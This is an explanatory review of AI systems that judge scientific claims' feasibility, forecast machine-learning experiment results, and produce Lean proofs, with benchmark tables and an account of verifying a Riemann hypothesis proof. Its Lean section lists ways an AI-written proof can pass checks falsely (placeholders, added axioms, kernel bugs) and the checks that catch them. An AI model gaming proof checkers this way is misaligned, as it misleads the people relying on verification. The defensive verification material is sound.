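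The list of unresolved questions may be the most useful part of the output, because an analyst can use it to decide what to ask an expert. FARSCAPE can also repeat an assessment daily, weekly or monthly, since a claim that is infeasible today may become feasible after a discovery. GTRI calls FARSCAPE a top performer in the first sprint but doesn't give its scores.

Other groups also split claims before checking them. *AutoVerifier* (Du, Dinh and colleagues, 2026) turns each technical claim into triples of subject, predicate and object, such as "fluorine additives – enable – cycling at 10 volts". It links the triples into a network and compares them within a document, across documents and with outside information.

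### Predicting results that are already known

To test a feasibility checker, researchers need to know whether each claim is feasible, and the checker must not have access to the answers. *MATTER-OF-FACT* (Jansen, Hassan and Wang, 2025) takes its claims from 500 arXiv papers from 2022 or later, 125 each on superconductors, semiconductors, batteries and aerospace materials. All have LaTeX source, which avoids PDF parsing errors.

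A language model read each paper and wrote pairs of claims, one true according to the paper and one false or infeasible. Its instructions ruled out giveaway wording such as "not". The final benchmark has 8,400 claims, half of them true, so random guessing would get 50% right. Each claim carries the date of its source paper, and a checker may use only information from before that date. This rule can be enforced on a checker's search tool, but not on what a model learned in training.

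Some of these claims are hard to judge in advance. One is that substituting germanium into the superconductor LaRu₃Si₂ raises its transition temperature, below which it conducts electricity without resistance, from 6.6 to 7.1 K. The paper reported no increase, so the reference answer is "infeasible". But no law of physics rules out a rise of half a degree, and even a specialist might have had to guess before the experiment. A claim in Matter-of-Fact can therefore be labelled "infeasible" simply because the experiment came out differently.

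Nobody knows what score is possible under the date limit. A materials scientist checked 100 of the claims against their source papers and agreed with 93 of the labels. After seeing the model's labels and explanations, the expert agreed with 99. These checks show that the labels match the papers, but the expert didn't try to predict the results without reading the papers.

Jansen and colleagues tested three models with five methods:

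| Accuracy | GPT-4o-mini | o4-mini | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | 65% | 58% | 70% |
| The same, with 20 worked examples | 66% | 71% | 72% |
| Examples, and a review of its own answer | 67% | 71% | 66% |
| Examples, and a search of earlier papers | 68% | 71% | 71% |
| Examples, and code the model wrote | 64% | 68% | 63% |

Retrieval added at most two points to the score with examples alone, but it had a much larger effect on the kinds of mistakes the models made. With examples alone, Claude was right on 87% of the true claims and 56% of the false ones. With retrieval, it was right on 64% and 77%. o4-mini also became stricter, while GPT-4o-mini became more lenient.

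Writing code didn't help any of the models, but to save money, the researchers gave each program only one attempt and ten minutes. The code-writing system they used normally allows 25 rounds of debugging and six hours. Coding agents have also improved a lot since then, so this result is probably the most out of date.

All 15 combinations scored 8 to 19 points lower on quantitative claims than on qualitative ones. The best one, Claude with examples, scored 63% on quantitative claims and 78% on qualitative ones. Jansen and colleagues suggest that a model needs some way to verify specific numbers. False numbers may also be harder to catch because they are often physically plausible, as in the germanium claim.

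These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and a current one would probably do better. However, *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) reports that skill at scientific reasoning does not guarantee good forecasts. It uses CUSP, a benchmark in which models predict scientific advances using only information from before a strict cutoff date.

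### Does it help to describe the experiments?

An analyst often knows that a team has run certain experiments but not what they showed. Mohammadi and colleagues tested what such partial information does to a model's verdict. They had a language model extract up to ten descriptions of experiments and up to five outcomes from the source paper of each claim. They then gave five models either the claim alone or the claim with some of this material. The table shows accuracy on 615 Matter-of-Fact claims, averaged over five runs:

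| Model | Claim alone | Half of the experiments | All experiments | All outcomes | All experiments and outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 68% | 67% | 70% | 66% | 66% |
| GPT-4o | 60% | 52% | 55% | 64% | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67% | 48% | 53% | 66% | 66% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64% | 53% | 57% | 66% | 65% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 65% | 55% | 57% | 66% | 66% |

Four of the five models became less accurate when given descriptions of experiments without their outcomes, and giving them only half of the descriptions lowered accuracy more than giving them all. With half of the descriptions, Gemini 2.5 Pro did no better than guessing. The fifth model, GPT-5.1, gained two points with all of the descriptions, but its scores varied by more than that between runs.

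Partial evidence sometimes helped. When given half of the outcomes and no experiments, four of the models did slightly better than with the claim alone, and GPT-5.1 did one point worse.

A second dataset, REASONS, contains only feasible claims, so a model that always answers "feasible" would score 100%. Full descriptions of the experiments raised GPT-4o's accuracy on it from 79% to 98% and helped three of the other models by 4 to 14 points, while GPT-5.1 stayed at 84%. These gains seem to contradict the results on the first dataset, but they may only show that the models answered "feasible" more often.

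GPT-4o may have done very well on REASONS and little better than chance on Matter-of-Fact because it answered "feasible" too often. A description of an experiment may make a claim look more credible, since it sounds as if someone has already done the work. Mohammadi and colleagues offer the related explanation that models give too much weight to whether the experiments and the claim are about the same topic, and too little to whether the experiments test the claim.

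In the table, outcomes raised accuracy for only three of the five models, by one to four points, although Mohammadi and colleagues conclude that outcomes tend to improve it. The correlation between verdicts and labels (the Matthews correlation coefficient) was lower for all five models with the full outcomes than with the claim alone.

When given summaries of the outcomes extracted from each paper, the five models all scored between 64% and 66%, although their scores had differed by eight points on the claim alone. These scores are oddly low, because the outcomes come from the paper that determines the reference answer. In tests by Jansen and colleagues, o4-mini was right on 96% of the claims when given the whole paper. The problem may lie in the summaries, since all five models shared them. Mohammadi and colleagues checked a sample of the summaries against the papers and report mostly good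 results, so this explanation needs a further test, which could be as simple as giving the models the full results sections.

### Claims that experts made up

As part of SciFy, Costello, Mayfield and colleagues (2026) instead recruited ten materials scientists to invent claims for *SFBench*, so that models were unlikely to have seen the answers in training. The benchmark has 197 claims about lithium-ion batteries, aerospace alloys, thin-film semiconductors and superconductors with the A15 crystal structure. Experts rated each claim on SciFy's scale, where +2 means 95% confidence that the claim is feasible and −2 means 95% confidence that it isn't.

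In SFBench, Costello and colleagues count a claim as feasible if a skilled team with appropriate resources could achieve it today. This standard is looser than the one DARPA ultimately wants, because the 2024 call also mentions limits on time and cost. For example, a million-dollar battery could meet SFBench's standard but be too expensive to use in a drone.

In one of the claims, researchers have made A15 alloys of vanadium, iron, cobalt, nickel and platinum that superconduct at up to 5.18 K. The expert rating is −2, with this argument:

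1. Iron, cobalt and nickel are magnetic at that temperature.
2. In a conventional superconductor, electrons travel in pairs, and fluctuations in magnetism break the pairs up.
3. Up to 80% of the alloy consists of magnetic elements, so conventional superconductivity is very unlikely to survive.

The claim is a good test of reasoning because the argument works even if no paper mentions this alloy. The argument isn't a proof, though, because it covers only conventional superconductivity. The claim doesn't specify the kind, and some known iron-based superconductors work differently. A rating of −2 allows for about a 5% chance of being wrong.

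After one expert wrote and rated a claim, a second expert rated it and recorded questions about the wording. If one rating was positive and the other negative, the first expert revised the text and, where the feedback justified it, the rating. The second expert then rated the new version. Weighted kappa between the two sets of ratings rose from 0.56 to 0.74.

Some of this increase is a real improvement, because many of the early claims were ambiguous. A claim about "low temperatures", for example, needs a figure before two people can judge it. But authors could change their ratings after reading the other expert's comments, so the final ratings are not fully independent, and two new experts might agree less often. Costello and colleagues found that experts struggled to judge claims outside their own speciality, even within the same subfield.

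The experts found infeasible claims much easier to write than feasible ones. For example, they could raise the share of one element in an alloy until the alloy's structure changed and it became brittle, then claim that someone had used it for a part that has to bend. Other experts would see the problem, even though no paper described the alloy. New feasible claims tended to be either obvious or impossible to agree on without an experiment. One claim, rated +2, is that an aluminium alloy can keep its grains at 10 microns or smaller while being stretched. According to its explanation, commercial alloys already have grains that small.

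This makes SFBench a better test of whether a system can recognise hype than of whether it can recognise a breakthrough, and SciFy needs systems that can do both. A system that dismissed every surprising claim would do well on the infeasible ones but miss the kind of technological surprise that DARPA exists to prevent.

Costello and colleagues tested o1, o3 and GPT-5 without web search. Each newer model agreed more with the experts, but none agreed with them as much as the experts agreed with each other. Each model's ratings barely changed across three runs, so averaging several runs would do little to correct its mistakes.

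### Rejecting a claim for lack of evidence

Vallurupalli and Ferraro (2026) report more recent SFBench results in *SMART*. Their method has a model list up to five things that a claim depends on and play an expert on each. In each role, the model writes pairs of opposite statements, such as that a certain protein strengthens or weakens the junctions between gut cells. It then keeps the statements it judges to be true, notes whether each supports or opposes the claim, and reaches a verdict from the whole set.

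The test used the 183 claims with a positive or negative rating and measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on feasible and infeasible claims. GPT-5.4-mini scored 71% with ordinary step-by-step reasoning and 75% with SMART. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 65% with either method. A four-point gain on 183 claims could easily be due to chance. Both models are small, so stronger ones may well score higher.

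SMART improved the models' reasons more than their verdicts. Models often called a claim false only because they knew of nothing to support it. Vallurupalli and Ferraro had GPT-5.6 Sol read the explanations and discount correct rejections that gave no better reason than this. GPT-5.4-mini's score then fell to 60% with ordinary reasoning but only to 70% with SMART. This filter is a little too strict, because an expert may reasonably doubt a claim that has no known support.

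A plain web search made the problem far worse. GPT-5.4-mini's balanced accuracy fell to 50%, and to almost zero after the filter. These figures imply that the model rejected nearly every claim, feasible or not, and nearly always for lack of evidence.

The instructions explain at least part of this. In the search condition, they were to judge whether the retrieved evidence supported the claim. Few documents could support a claim that an expert had just invented, so "no" was often a correct answer. To assess feasibility, it would be better to ask what the documents imply about whether the technology could work.

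### What agreement with experts is worth

Scientific American reported in its May 2026 issue that all the teams in the first sprint had reached DARPA's goal of "moderate" agreement with the human experts. The teams had 48 hours to assess the claims, which numbered more than 200 according to GTRI. Moderate agreement usually means a kappa between 0.41 and 0.60. The SFBench experts' own agreement was in that range before they revised their claims, so a system near the top of the range would agree with an expert about as well as the experts first agreed with each other. Once the wording is clear, though, the fairer comparison is with the experts' 0.74.

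DARPA's goal of 0.8 for the last sprint is higher than that, but still possible in principle, because an ideal system would agree with an expert more closely than a second expert does. Suppose two experts make random errors that are independent and equally large, and treat weighted kappa as a correlation, which it resembles. If the experts agree with each other at 0.74, a system that always gave the ideal rating would reach √0.74, or about 0.86, with either of them. If they agree only at 0.56, the limit is about 0.75, and no system could be expected to reach 0.8. Whether the goal can be reached for quantum computing therefore depends on how well quantum experts agree with each other.

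The experts may also be wrong in ways that a second opinion doesn't reveal. Kerce told Scientific American that the AI analysis led the experts to change their assessment "19 percent of the time". This figure is one team leader's recollection, and DARPA was still compiling the official numbers. Kerce attributes the changes to the systems' ability to connect facts from more literature than a person can hold in mind.

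If that is right, some of the original reference answers were wrong, and the systems lost points for correct answers. But a fluent argument can also persuade an expert who was right to begin with, and the figure alone doesn't show which happened. If the organisers scored the systems against ratings that experts had changed after reading the systems' arguments, the scores would be too high.

DARPA could measure how much of the change is due to persuasion alone by including some deliberately wrong analyses. If experts changed their ratings almost as often after reading those, the 19% would be weak evidence of the systems' quality.

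Experiments would be better still, since Costello and colleagues describe feasibility as an opinion rather than a fact. Some of the claims look testable in an ordinary laboratory. One is that a certain battery material, coated on carbon cloth, can flex repeatedly without cracking, which the experts rated −1. Testing even twenty such claims would show whether the systems or the experts are right more often when they disagree. Only a successful test would settle a claim, because a failure might just mean that the team lacked the skill or resources.

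When the Scientific American article appeared, the AI sprint was under evaluation and the quantum computing sprint was to follow. DARPA had apparently not published scores from either by early December 2026. GTRI is already helping the agency build a related tool, Tech Council in a Box, to help staff screen research proposals. It is supposed to flag technical risks and raise questions for a person to consider, which is a sensible role for a system with only moderate agreement. But many of the proposals will be for new technologies that might just be feasible, and the SFBench experts found claims about such technologies the hardest to write and to agree on.

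## Can a language model predict whether a machine-learning method will work?

Forecasts about machine-learning methods are easier to check than claims in materials science. A computer can run a proposed method, often within hours, and the result shows whether the forecast was right. Testing a claim in materials science can take a laboratory and months of work, so the reference answer often has to be an expert's opinion.

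These forecasts could also save a lot of computing time, even if they were mediocre. Agents now propose and test machine-learning ideas on their own, and Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Research Preference Models* that an agent can write far more candidates than it has the compute to run.

### Which of two published methods did better?

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first benchmark for this task. It uses pairs of methods that a conference paper had compared, such as two ways of jailbreaking a model (getting it to answer requests it should refuse). A language model reads a summary of each method without its results and predicts which one did better on most of the conference paper's benchmarks. The test set has 1,585 pairs, each with at least one method published after GPT-4.1's knowledge cutoff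 in June 2024.

Models often favour whichever option comes first, so Wen and colleagues showed each pair of methods in both orders and gave credit only if the model picked the better one both times. GPT-4.1 scored 51.9%, even with retrieval, and reasoning models such as o3 did about the same or slightly better.

Wen and colleagues describe this as no better than guessing, but that depends on how the guesses are made. A program that tosses a coin every time it sees a pair would be right in both orders only 25% of the time. One that chooses at random once per pair and gives the same answer in both orders would score 50%. GPT-4.1 may be a little better at predicting than its score suggests, if it often changed its answer when the order changed.

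Fine-tuning (further training) made a much larger difference. GPT-4.1 scored 77.0% after fine-tuning on 6,000 older pairs labelled with the winner. Fine-tuning it on its own written reasoning didn't help, probably because much of that reasoning was unsound.

Retrieval helped only when the model got more than abstracts. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 scored 42.0% on 600 of the pairs without retrieval and 38.8% with the abstracts of related papers. It scored 53.0% with summaries of the whole papers, written to answer its search query. Abstracts often leave out the comparisons with specific competing methods needed for a forecast, and they biased the model towards older methods. Ai and colleagues found a smaller gain from full texts when they tested claims in other sciences.

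Wen and colleagues also compared the fine-tuned system with 25 researchers in natural language processing, five for each of five topics. On 45 pairs, the system got 29 right (64.4%) and the experts' majority vote got 22 right (48.9%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. Counting only the best expert on each topic raises the experts' score to 60.0%, but this overstates their accuracy because Wen and colleagues chose the best experts using the same 45 pairs.

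### Did the system learn a shortcut?

In a paper's tables, the new method usually beats the older ones, so a model could do well just by picking the newer method. Wen and colleagues removed the dates from the summaries and found that accuracy was about as high when the older method had won as when the newer one had. Adding the names of ten famous laboratories to the losing method's summary also made little difference, but the system slightly favoured longer descriptions.

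They then had a language model suggest other features that the system might rely on, and tested 289 of them. On average, the system was right 81.3% of the time when the feature pointed to the winner and 68.5% when it didn't. This suggests that the system relies on such features somewhat, but that they don't explain most of its accuracy. Some of this reliance may be justified, since a method designed for one task may do better on that task.

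The hardest test used 33 comparisons from unpublished projects, so the results could not have been in the system's training data. People had spent an average of 103 hours carrying out each idea. The system got 21 comparisons right (63.6%), which is encouraging, but random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time.

### A much smaller trained model

In May 2026, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan showed in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* that this kind of training also works on a small model. They built 11,488 pairs from Papers with Code, a website that ranked methods by their benchmark scores. Under the same scoring rule as in the earlier study, Qwen3-8B, an open model, scored 20.1% before training and 77.1% after it. GPT-5 scored 61.1% without special training.

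The model's score of 77.1% probably overstates how well it would forecast new research. The training and test pairs came from the same years, so the model could learn which kinds of method tended to win in each period. On 705 pairs from newer leaderboards outside language processing, such as speech synthesis, it scored 45.7%, about the same as GPT-5.

Mule and colleagues also tested their models on Wen and colleagues' test set, though the copy they used had 1,750 pairs instead of 1,585. Their best model on this set, which was trained to reason before answering, scored 67.5%. GPT-4.1 scored well below that before fine-tuning and reached 77.0% afterwards. The reasoning model often gave superficial reasons, sometimes preferring an idea for being "more recent" when neither description contained a date.

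### How much will the score change?

Predicting which of two methods will score higher doesn't tell a researcher whether the difference is worth the computing time. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) asked models to forecast the new score each idea would produce, and ran every idea to find the actual score.

The study used eight past competitions from Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning contests, and started each from a mediocre working solution. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3 each proposed four changes to that solution, then two more changes to each of the four results. This produced 12 ideas per model for each competition, or 288 in total, of which 269 gave usable data. For half of the ideas, the models were told to make the score worse with a change that a competent researcher might honestly suggest.

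Five models then received the task, the current code and its score, the idea, and the exact changes to the code. To compare score changes across tasks, Bansal and colleagues divided each change by the standard deviation of the changes on that task.

| Model | Direction right | R² | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 82% | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 78% | 0.41 | 0.57 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76% | 0.38 | 0.56 |
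| GLM-5.3 | 72% | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| Kimi K3 | 69% | 0.13 | 0.21 |

About 43% of the ideas improved the score, so always predicting "worse" would have been right up to 57% of the time. R², the square of the correlation between forecasts and results, is the share of variation they have in common.

One of the best ideas came from Fable 5.1, for a contest to predict which online requests for a free pizza succeed. It suggested adding a column showing whether the giver's username is known. Opus 5.5 forecast a gain of 2.96 standard deviations, and the actual gain was 2.75. Kimi K3 forecast a loss, even though a known giver nearly reveals that the request succeeded. Opus 5.5 was badly wrong about a change to a dog-breed classifier. It forecast a loss of 1.29, but the score rose by 1.00.

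Accuracy also varied a lot between tasks. The R² for Opus 5.5 was 0.94 on toxic comments but 0.39 on dog breeds. Each task had only about 34 ideas, so a few large changes can strongly affect these figures.

### What an R² of 0.49 is worth

Bansal and colleagues give a rule for interpreting R² when an agent has to choose from many ideas. On average, the idea with the highest forecast achieves √R² of the best idea's gain over the average idea. For Opus 5.5, which has an R² of 0.49, that is 70%.

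The rule assumes that forecasts and results both follow a bell curve. √R² is the correlation between them, and the rule works like this for a list of ten ideas:

1. The best of the ten results is, on average, about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean.
2. The highest of the ten forecasts is also about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean forecast.
3. With a correlation of 0.7, an idea with that forecast has an average result 0.7 × 1.54 = 1.08 standard deviations above the mean.
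4. The choice therefore achieves 1.08 / 1.54 = 70% of what the best idea would.

An agent is trying to improve its current score, so an idea's gain should be measured from that score rather than from the average idea. Suppose the average idea lowers the score by one standard deviation. The best of ten ideas then raises it by 0.54 standard deviations, but the idea that Opus 5.5 ranks highest raises it by only 0.08. The model's choice therefore achieves 15% of the best idea's gain, compared with 70% when gains are measured from the average idea.

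The R² may also be higher than it would be in ordinary use. Deliberately including harmful ideas spreads the results out, which makes them easier to tell apart. Prediction would probably be harder for an agent choosing among ideas that are all meant to help.

### Are the forecasts too cautious?

Each slope in the table is the average rise in the forecast when the actual change is one standard deviation larger. All the slopes are below 1, so every model underestimated large changes. When the score rose by two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 had forecast a rise of about 1.2.

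Some of this is sensible, because a forecaster that can't tell which ideas will have a big effect should keep its forecasts closer to the average. If it does this perfectly, the slope equals R², which would be 0.49 for Opus 5.5. The actual slope was 0.61, so its forecasts were, if anything, slightly too far from the average given the information it had.

A user sees the forecast before the result, so the average result for a given forecast is the more useful figure. For Opus 5.5, dividing R² by the slope gives 0.49 / 0.61 = 0.80, so when it forecasts a gain of one standard deviation, the user should expect a gain of about 0.8 standard deviations. The same calculation gives about 0.6 for Kimi K3.

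Bansal and colleagues ran each idea only once, so the highest achievable R² is unknown. Training a model involves randomness, so even a perfect forecaster would get some results wrong. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured this effect on a different set of 1,173 experiments by repeating 24 of them nine times each. Predicting no change in the score gave an error of 0.61 on their scale, and a perfect forecaster would still have an error of at least 0.21. The best models' error was about halfway between these two figures.

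### What makes the forecasts better?

More reasoning helps strong models. Bansal and colleagues found that R² rose from 0.35 at the lowest reasoning setting to 0.49 at the highest for Opus 5.5, but barely changed for GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.

Language models seem to predict better whether a method will work when they can read the results of earlier experiments. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 2,653 experiments on training and running language models. Claude Opus 5 ranked changes whose results it had not seen, and its rankings had an average correlation of 0.51 with the true order. The correlation rose to 0.77 when it could also read the results of other changes to the same system. On one system, where they tested 13 models, the weakest model with past results (0.64) did slightly better than the strongest without them (0.62).

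Results from other systems also helped, though they can mislead a simpler method. A program that averaged the results of similar changes elsewhere forecast that a variant of Muon, an algorithm for updating a model's weights, would improve one system. That system already used Muon, and the variant made it worse. Claude Opus 5 forecast the loss almost exactly, even without any past results.

Short trial runs also help predict whether a method will work. In *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had models compare programs that agents had written for the same task. DeepSeek-V3.2 picked the better of two programs 61.5% of the time, but its accuracy fell to 31% when it had to pick the best from a longer list. In a similar test by Foster and colleagues, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored between 65% and 67% when given the plans,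 code and earlier results. Accuracy rose to 79% with five minutes of small experiments and to 84% with four hours.

These forecasts can save time. When Foster and colleagues added them to a research agent that normally ran for 24 hours, it reached the same average score in about 15 hours. This was true with or without the small experiments, which improve the choices but take time to run.

In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) showed GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 the first 20% of each run in 36 pairs of training runs, along with a description of a code change that would take effect later. Both language models picked the better run in every pair, but every pair involved the same change, which froze part of the model being trained early in training, so the result is closer to one correct forecast than to 36. The language models did worse at spotting runs that were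 about to fail, and no method in the study did so reliably.

### Have models improved since 2025?

It is tempting to read the rise from 52% in 2025 to 82% in 2026 as progress, but the two figures measure different things:

| Study | What the model judges | Score from guessing | Without special training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Two published methods | 25–50% | 51.9% (GPT-4.1) | 77.0% |
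| Mule and colleagues | Two methods on one leaderboard | 25–50% | 61.1% (GPT-5) | 77.1% |
| Foster and colleagues | Two candidate programs | 50% | 67.4% | – |
| Bansal and colleagues | Whether one change helps | Up to 57% | 82% (Claude Opus 5.5) | – |

The 2025 test compared published methods that were serious rivals, and the model had only descriptions of them. In the 2026 test, the model could see the working code, its current score and every line that would change, and half of the ideas came from a request for a harmful change. The 2025 test also required two consistent answers for each pair, while the 2026 test required only one answer. Current models are probably better at this, but we can't tell from these figures by how much.

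A fair comparison would give the old and new models the same ideas and information, score them by the same rule, and use only results from after every model's knowledge cutoff. It would also need human experts, whom Bansal and colleagues didn't test. Jaffe and Sherburn compared models with experts, but on choosing experiments rather than forecasting their results. Opus 5.5 matched the scores of the best expert attempts using less than half as much computing time, though the margin of error was wide.

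Much of the material for such a comparison already exists. The 288 ideas could form as many as 624 pairs that started from the same code, and both the fine-tuned GPT-4.1 and current models could judge them. Each run takes at most 15 minutes, so one machine could run each of the 269 usable ideas five times in about two weeks, which would show how much the results vary by chance.

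## What does a computer-checked proof establish?

Rechecking a formal proof gives the same verdict, unlike rerunning a machine-learning experiment, where the score can change. This is because the check applies only the rules of a logic, with no sampling or judgement.

### A proof in three steps

In Lean, the first section's theorem about even numbers can look like this:

```
theorem even_sum (a b m n : Nat) (ha : a = 2 * m) (hb : b = 2 * n) :
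    a + b = 2 * (m + n) := by
  rw [ha, hb, Nat.mul_add]
```

The first two lines are the statement. The letters a, b, m and n stand for natural numbers, `ha` and `hb` are names for the assumptions that a = 2m and b = 2n, and the conclusion is that a + b = 2(m + n). The last line is the proof. The command `rw`, short for "rewrite", replaces one side of an equation with the other:

1. `ha` turns the conclusion into 2m + b = 2(m + n).
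2. `hb` turns that into 2m + 2n = 2(m + n).
3. `Nat.mul_add`, a library theorem that x(y + z) = xy + xz, turns that into 2m + 2n = 2m + 2n. The two sides now match, so the proof is complete.

The `rw` command writes out a longer version of the proof, called a proof term, which names the rule behind every step. The kernel checks this term, so it doesn't rely on `rw` being right. For steps 1 and 2, it confirms that `ha` and `hb` are among the assumptions and that substituting them gives the next equation. For step 3, it looks up `Nat.mul_add`, substitutes 2, m and n for x, y and z, and confirms that the result is the equation the step needs. Finally, it confirms that the two sides are the same. If the conclusion had been 2(m + n) + 1, the kernel would have rejected any proof term, because the statement would be false.

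The kernel checks a proof term the same way whether a professor or a language model wrote it, so a user has to trust the kernel, the axioms and the statement, but not the author. Checking that the formal statement matches the theorem people have in mind is a separate and sometimes hard problem.

### What can still go wrong

The manual for Lean puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as code that someone wrote to deceive, and recommends the strictest checks for both. Each of these problems has its own remedy:

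| Problem | How to catch it |
|---|---|
| The author marked an unfinished step with `sorry`, which makes Lean assume it | List the theorem's axioms, which will include `sorryAx` |
| The author added an axiom | List the axioms and look for any beyond the three standard ones |
| The proof relies on compiled code outside the kernel | List the axioms, which in versions up to 4.28 will include `Lean.trustCompiler` |
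| A program inserted a theorem without sending it to the kernel | Replay every stored proof through the kernel |
| Code in the proof tampers with the statement or the checking software | Build the proof in a sandbox and compare its statement with a trusted copy |
| The kernel has a bug | Check the proof with other kernels |

An added axiom can make a proof worthless. Someone could declare the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom and then prove it in one line, and the kernel would accept the proof because the theorem does follow from the axioms. The command `#print axioms` reveals this by listing every axiom that a theorem depends on, directly or indirectly. Lean's three standard axioms are general principles, such as the principle that two statements are equal if each implies the other.

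Compiled code is a subtler risk. Lean can run a large calculation as an ordinary compiled program and accept the result without checking it in the kernel. This is faster, but the proof then also depends on the compiler. If the program and the kernel would ever give different answers, someone could use the difference to prove a false statement.

Lean's *Comparator* tool combines several of the checks. The user writes the statement in a separate file, with `sorry` in place of a proof. Comparator builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits what the code can change, and exports it as plain data. If the proof passes, the tool guarantees that it proves the user's statement, uses only permitted axioms and is accepted by the kernel, assuming that the sandbox is secure and the kernel is correct.

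### When the kernel is wrong

In July 2026, Lean's kernel accepted a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually leads to 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Ramana Kumar published the disproof, which was produced with AI assistance and contained no `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof.

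According to de Moura's *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026), the kernel had skipped a check on one kind of data-type definition. Lean normally catches a faulty definition before it reaches the kernel, but a program can bypass that stage. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of "False", from which any statement can be proved. Lean's developers posted a fix within an hour of the report.

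The disproof had also passed nanoda, an independent kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in the programming language Rust. Nanoda made the check that Lean's kernel had skipped, but it had an unrelated bug, and the disproof exploited the bugs in both kernels. Nanoda's developers had already fixed their bug, so an up-to-date copy would have rejected the disproof.

Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that got past a proof assistant's kernel. Two days later, de Moura, who created Lean, reported some evidence for independent checkers. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had used an AI specialised in cybersecurity to look for more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and nanoda, an independent checker, caught all the mistakes the AI found. These came from a deliberate search, not from a false proof in circulation, so they don't contradict Paulson's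 observation. But they show that a second kernel can block errors that the first lets through.

A second kernel helps less if it shares code or ideas with the first. The lean4lean kernel had the same bug as the official one because it copied the faulty part of the design. A second kernel also helps less if someone deliberately looks for a proof that exploits a bug in each kernel, and language models have made such searches easier. Breitner's *Riemann con leche* (2026) describes a short spike in kernel bugs during 2026, although Breitner has not seen an AI agent try to exploit one without being asked.

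Breitner responded with con-leche, a kernel with a proof of its reliability. Claude wrote both under his close supervision. The proof shows that con-leche can't accept a contradiction as long as set theory, which most of mathematics rests on, is consistent. Breitner then used AI to translate the program into Rust, with a proof that the translation follows the same algorithm. The two versions use different compilers, which are unlikely to have the same bug.

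De Moura's *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) notes that Lean's official kernel checked the proof about con-leche, which introduces some circularity. A bug in the official kernel could in principle have caused it to accept a faulty proof. This would matter only if con-leche were also faulty, in a way that the false theorem under test happened to exploit, which is much less likely than a bug in a single kernel. Since October, Lean has shipped with nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and the Rust translation, con-ron, and one command runs them all.

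### The Riemann hypothesis

A month later, mathematicians needed these tools for one of the most famous problems in their field. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis is that every other zero has real part 1/2. Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, states this in two lines of code, with an extra technical condition that excludes the number 1. The zeta function has no value at 1, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns it a value there by convention.

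People had settled on a formal statement well before anyone had a proof, so the AI could not choose an easier version. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the work that added the statement to Mathlib 20 months earlier.

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) describes the release as a four-page note and Lean source code, with no paper. The code had about 17 million lines in 175,187 files. It proved five theorems, including the Riemann hypothesis and the corresponding statement for the Dirichlet L-functions, a larger family of functions.

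Andrew Sutherland of MIT, who edits a number theory journal, had most of the checks done that day. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) lists each check with its result. The exported proof took up 62 gigabytes. Nanoda accepted it in 28 minutes and con-leche in just over three.

The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the statement and the proof were correct. It applied four criteria that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published nine days earlier in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). The formal statement must match the informal one, the code must compile, the code must prove that statement, and the proof must be valid.

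The main checks from the first two days were these:

| Check | Result | What it ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| Experts read Mathlib's statement | Correct | A formal statement that differs from the Riemann hypothesis |
| Compile all the files | No errors | Missing or broken code |
| List the axioms behind the five theorems | Only the three standard ones | Uses of `sorry`, added axioms and reliance on compiled code |
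| Replay every file through Lean's kernel | All accepted | Theorems that had bypassed the kernel |
| Compare the copy of Mathlib with the official one | Identical | Altered definitions, such as a doctored zeta function |
| Compare the theorem with a separate file that imports only Mathlib | Identical, according to two tools | A proof of some other statement |
| Check with nanoda and lean4lean | Accepted | A bug found only in the official kernel |
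| Check with con-leche and con-ron | Accepted | A flaw in Lean's logic, if set theory is consistent |

Lean4lean at first ran out of steps on five of the 175,187 files, but accepted them once Sutherland raised the limit. The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean couldn't process the proof because they didn't support one kind of definition in it. Neither had found an error, and a newer version of con-leche accepted the proof the same evening.

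Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo started again from Alpöge's files. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports four checks that finished on November 21: a full compile, the list of axioms, a replay through Lean's kernel and a run of nanoda. None found an error. Rubinstein also scanned the source files for anything that could introduce an unproved assumption, and published the scripts so others could repeat the checks.

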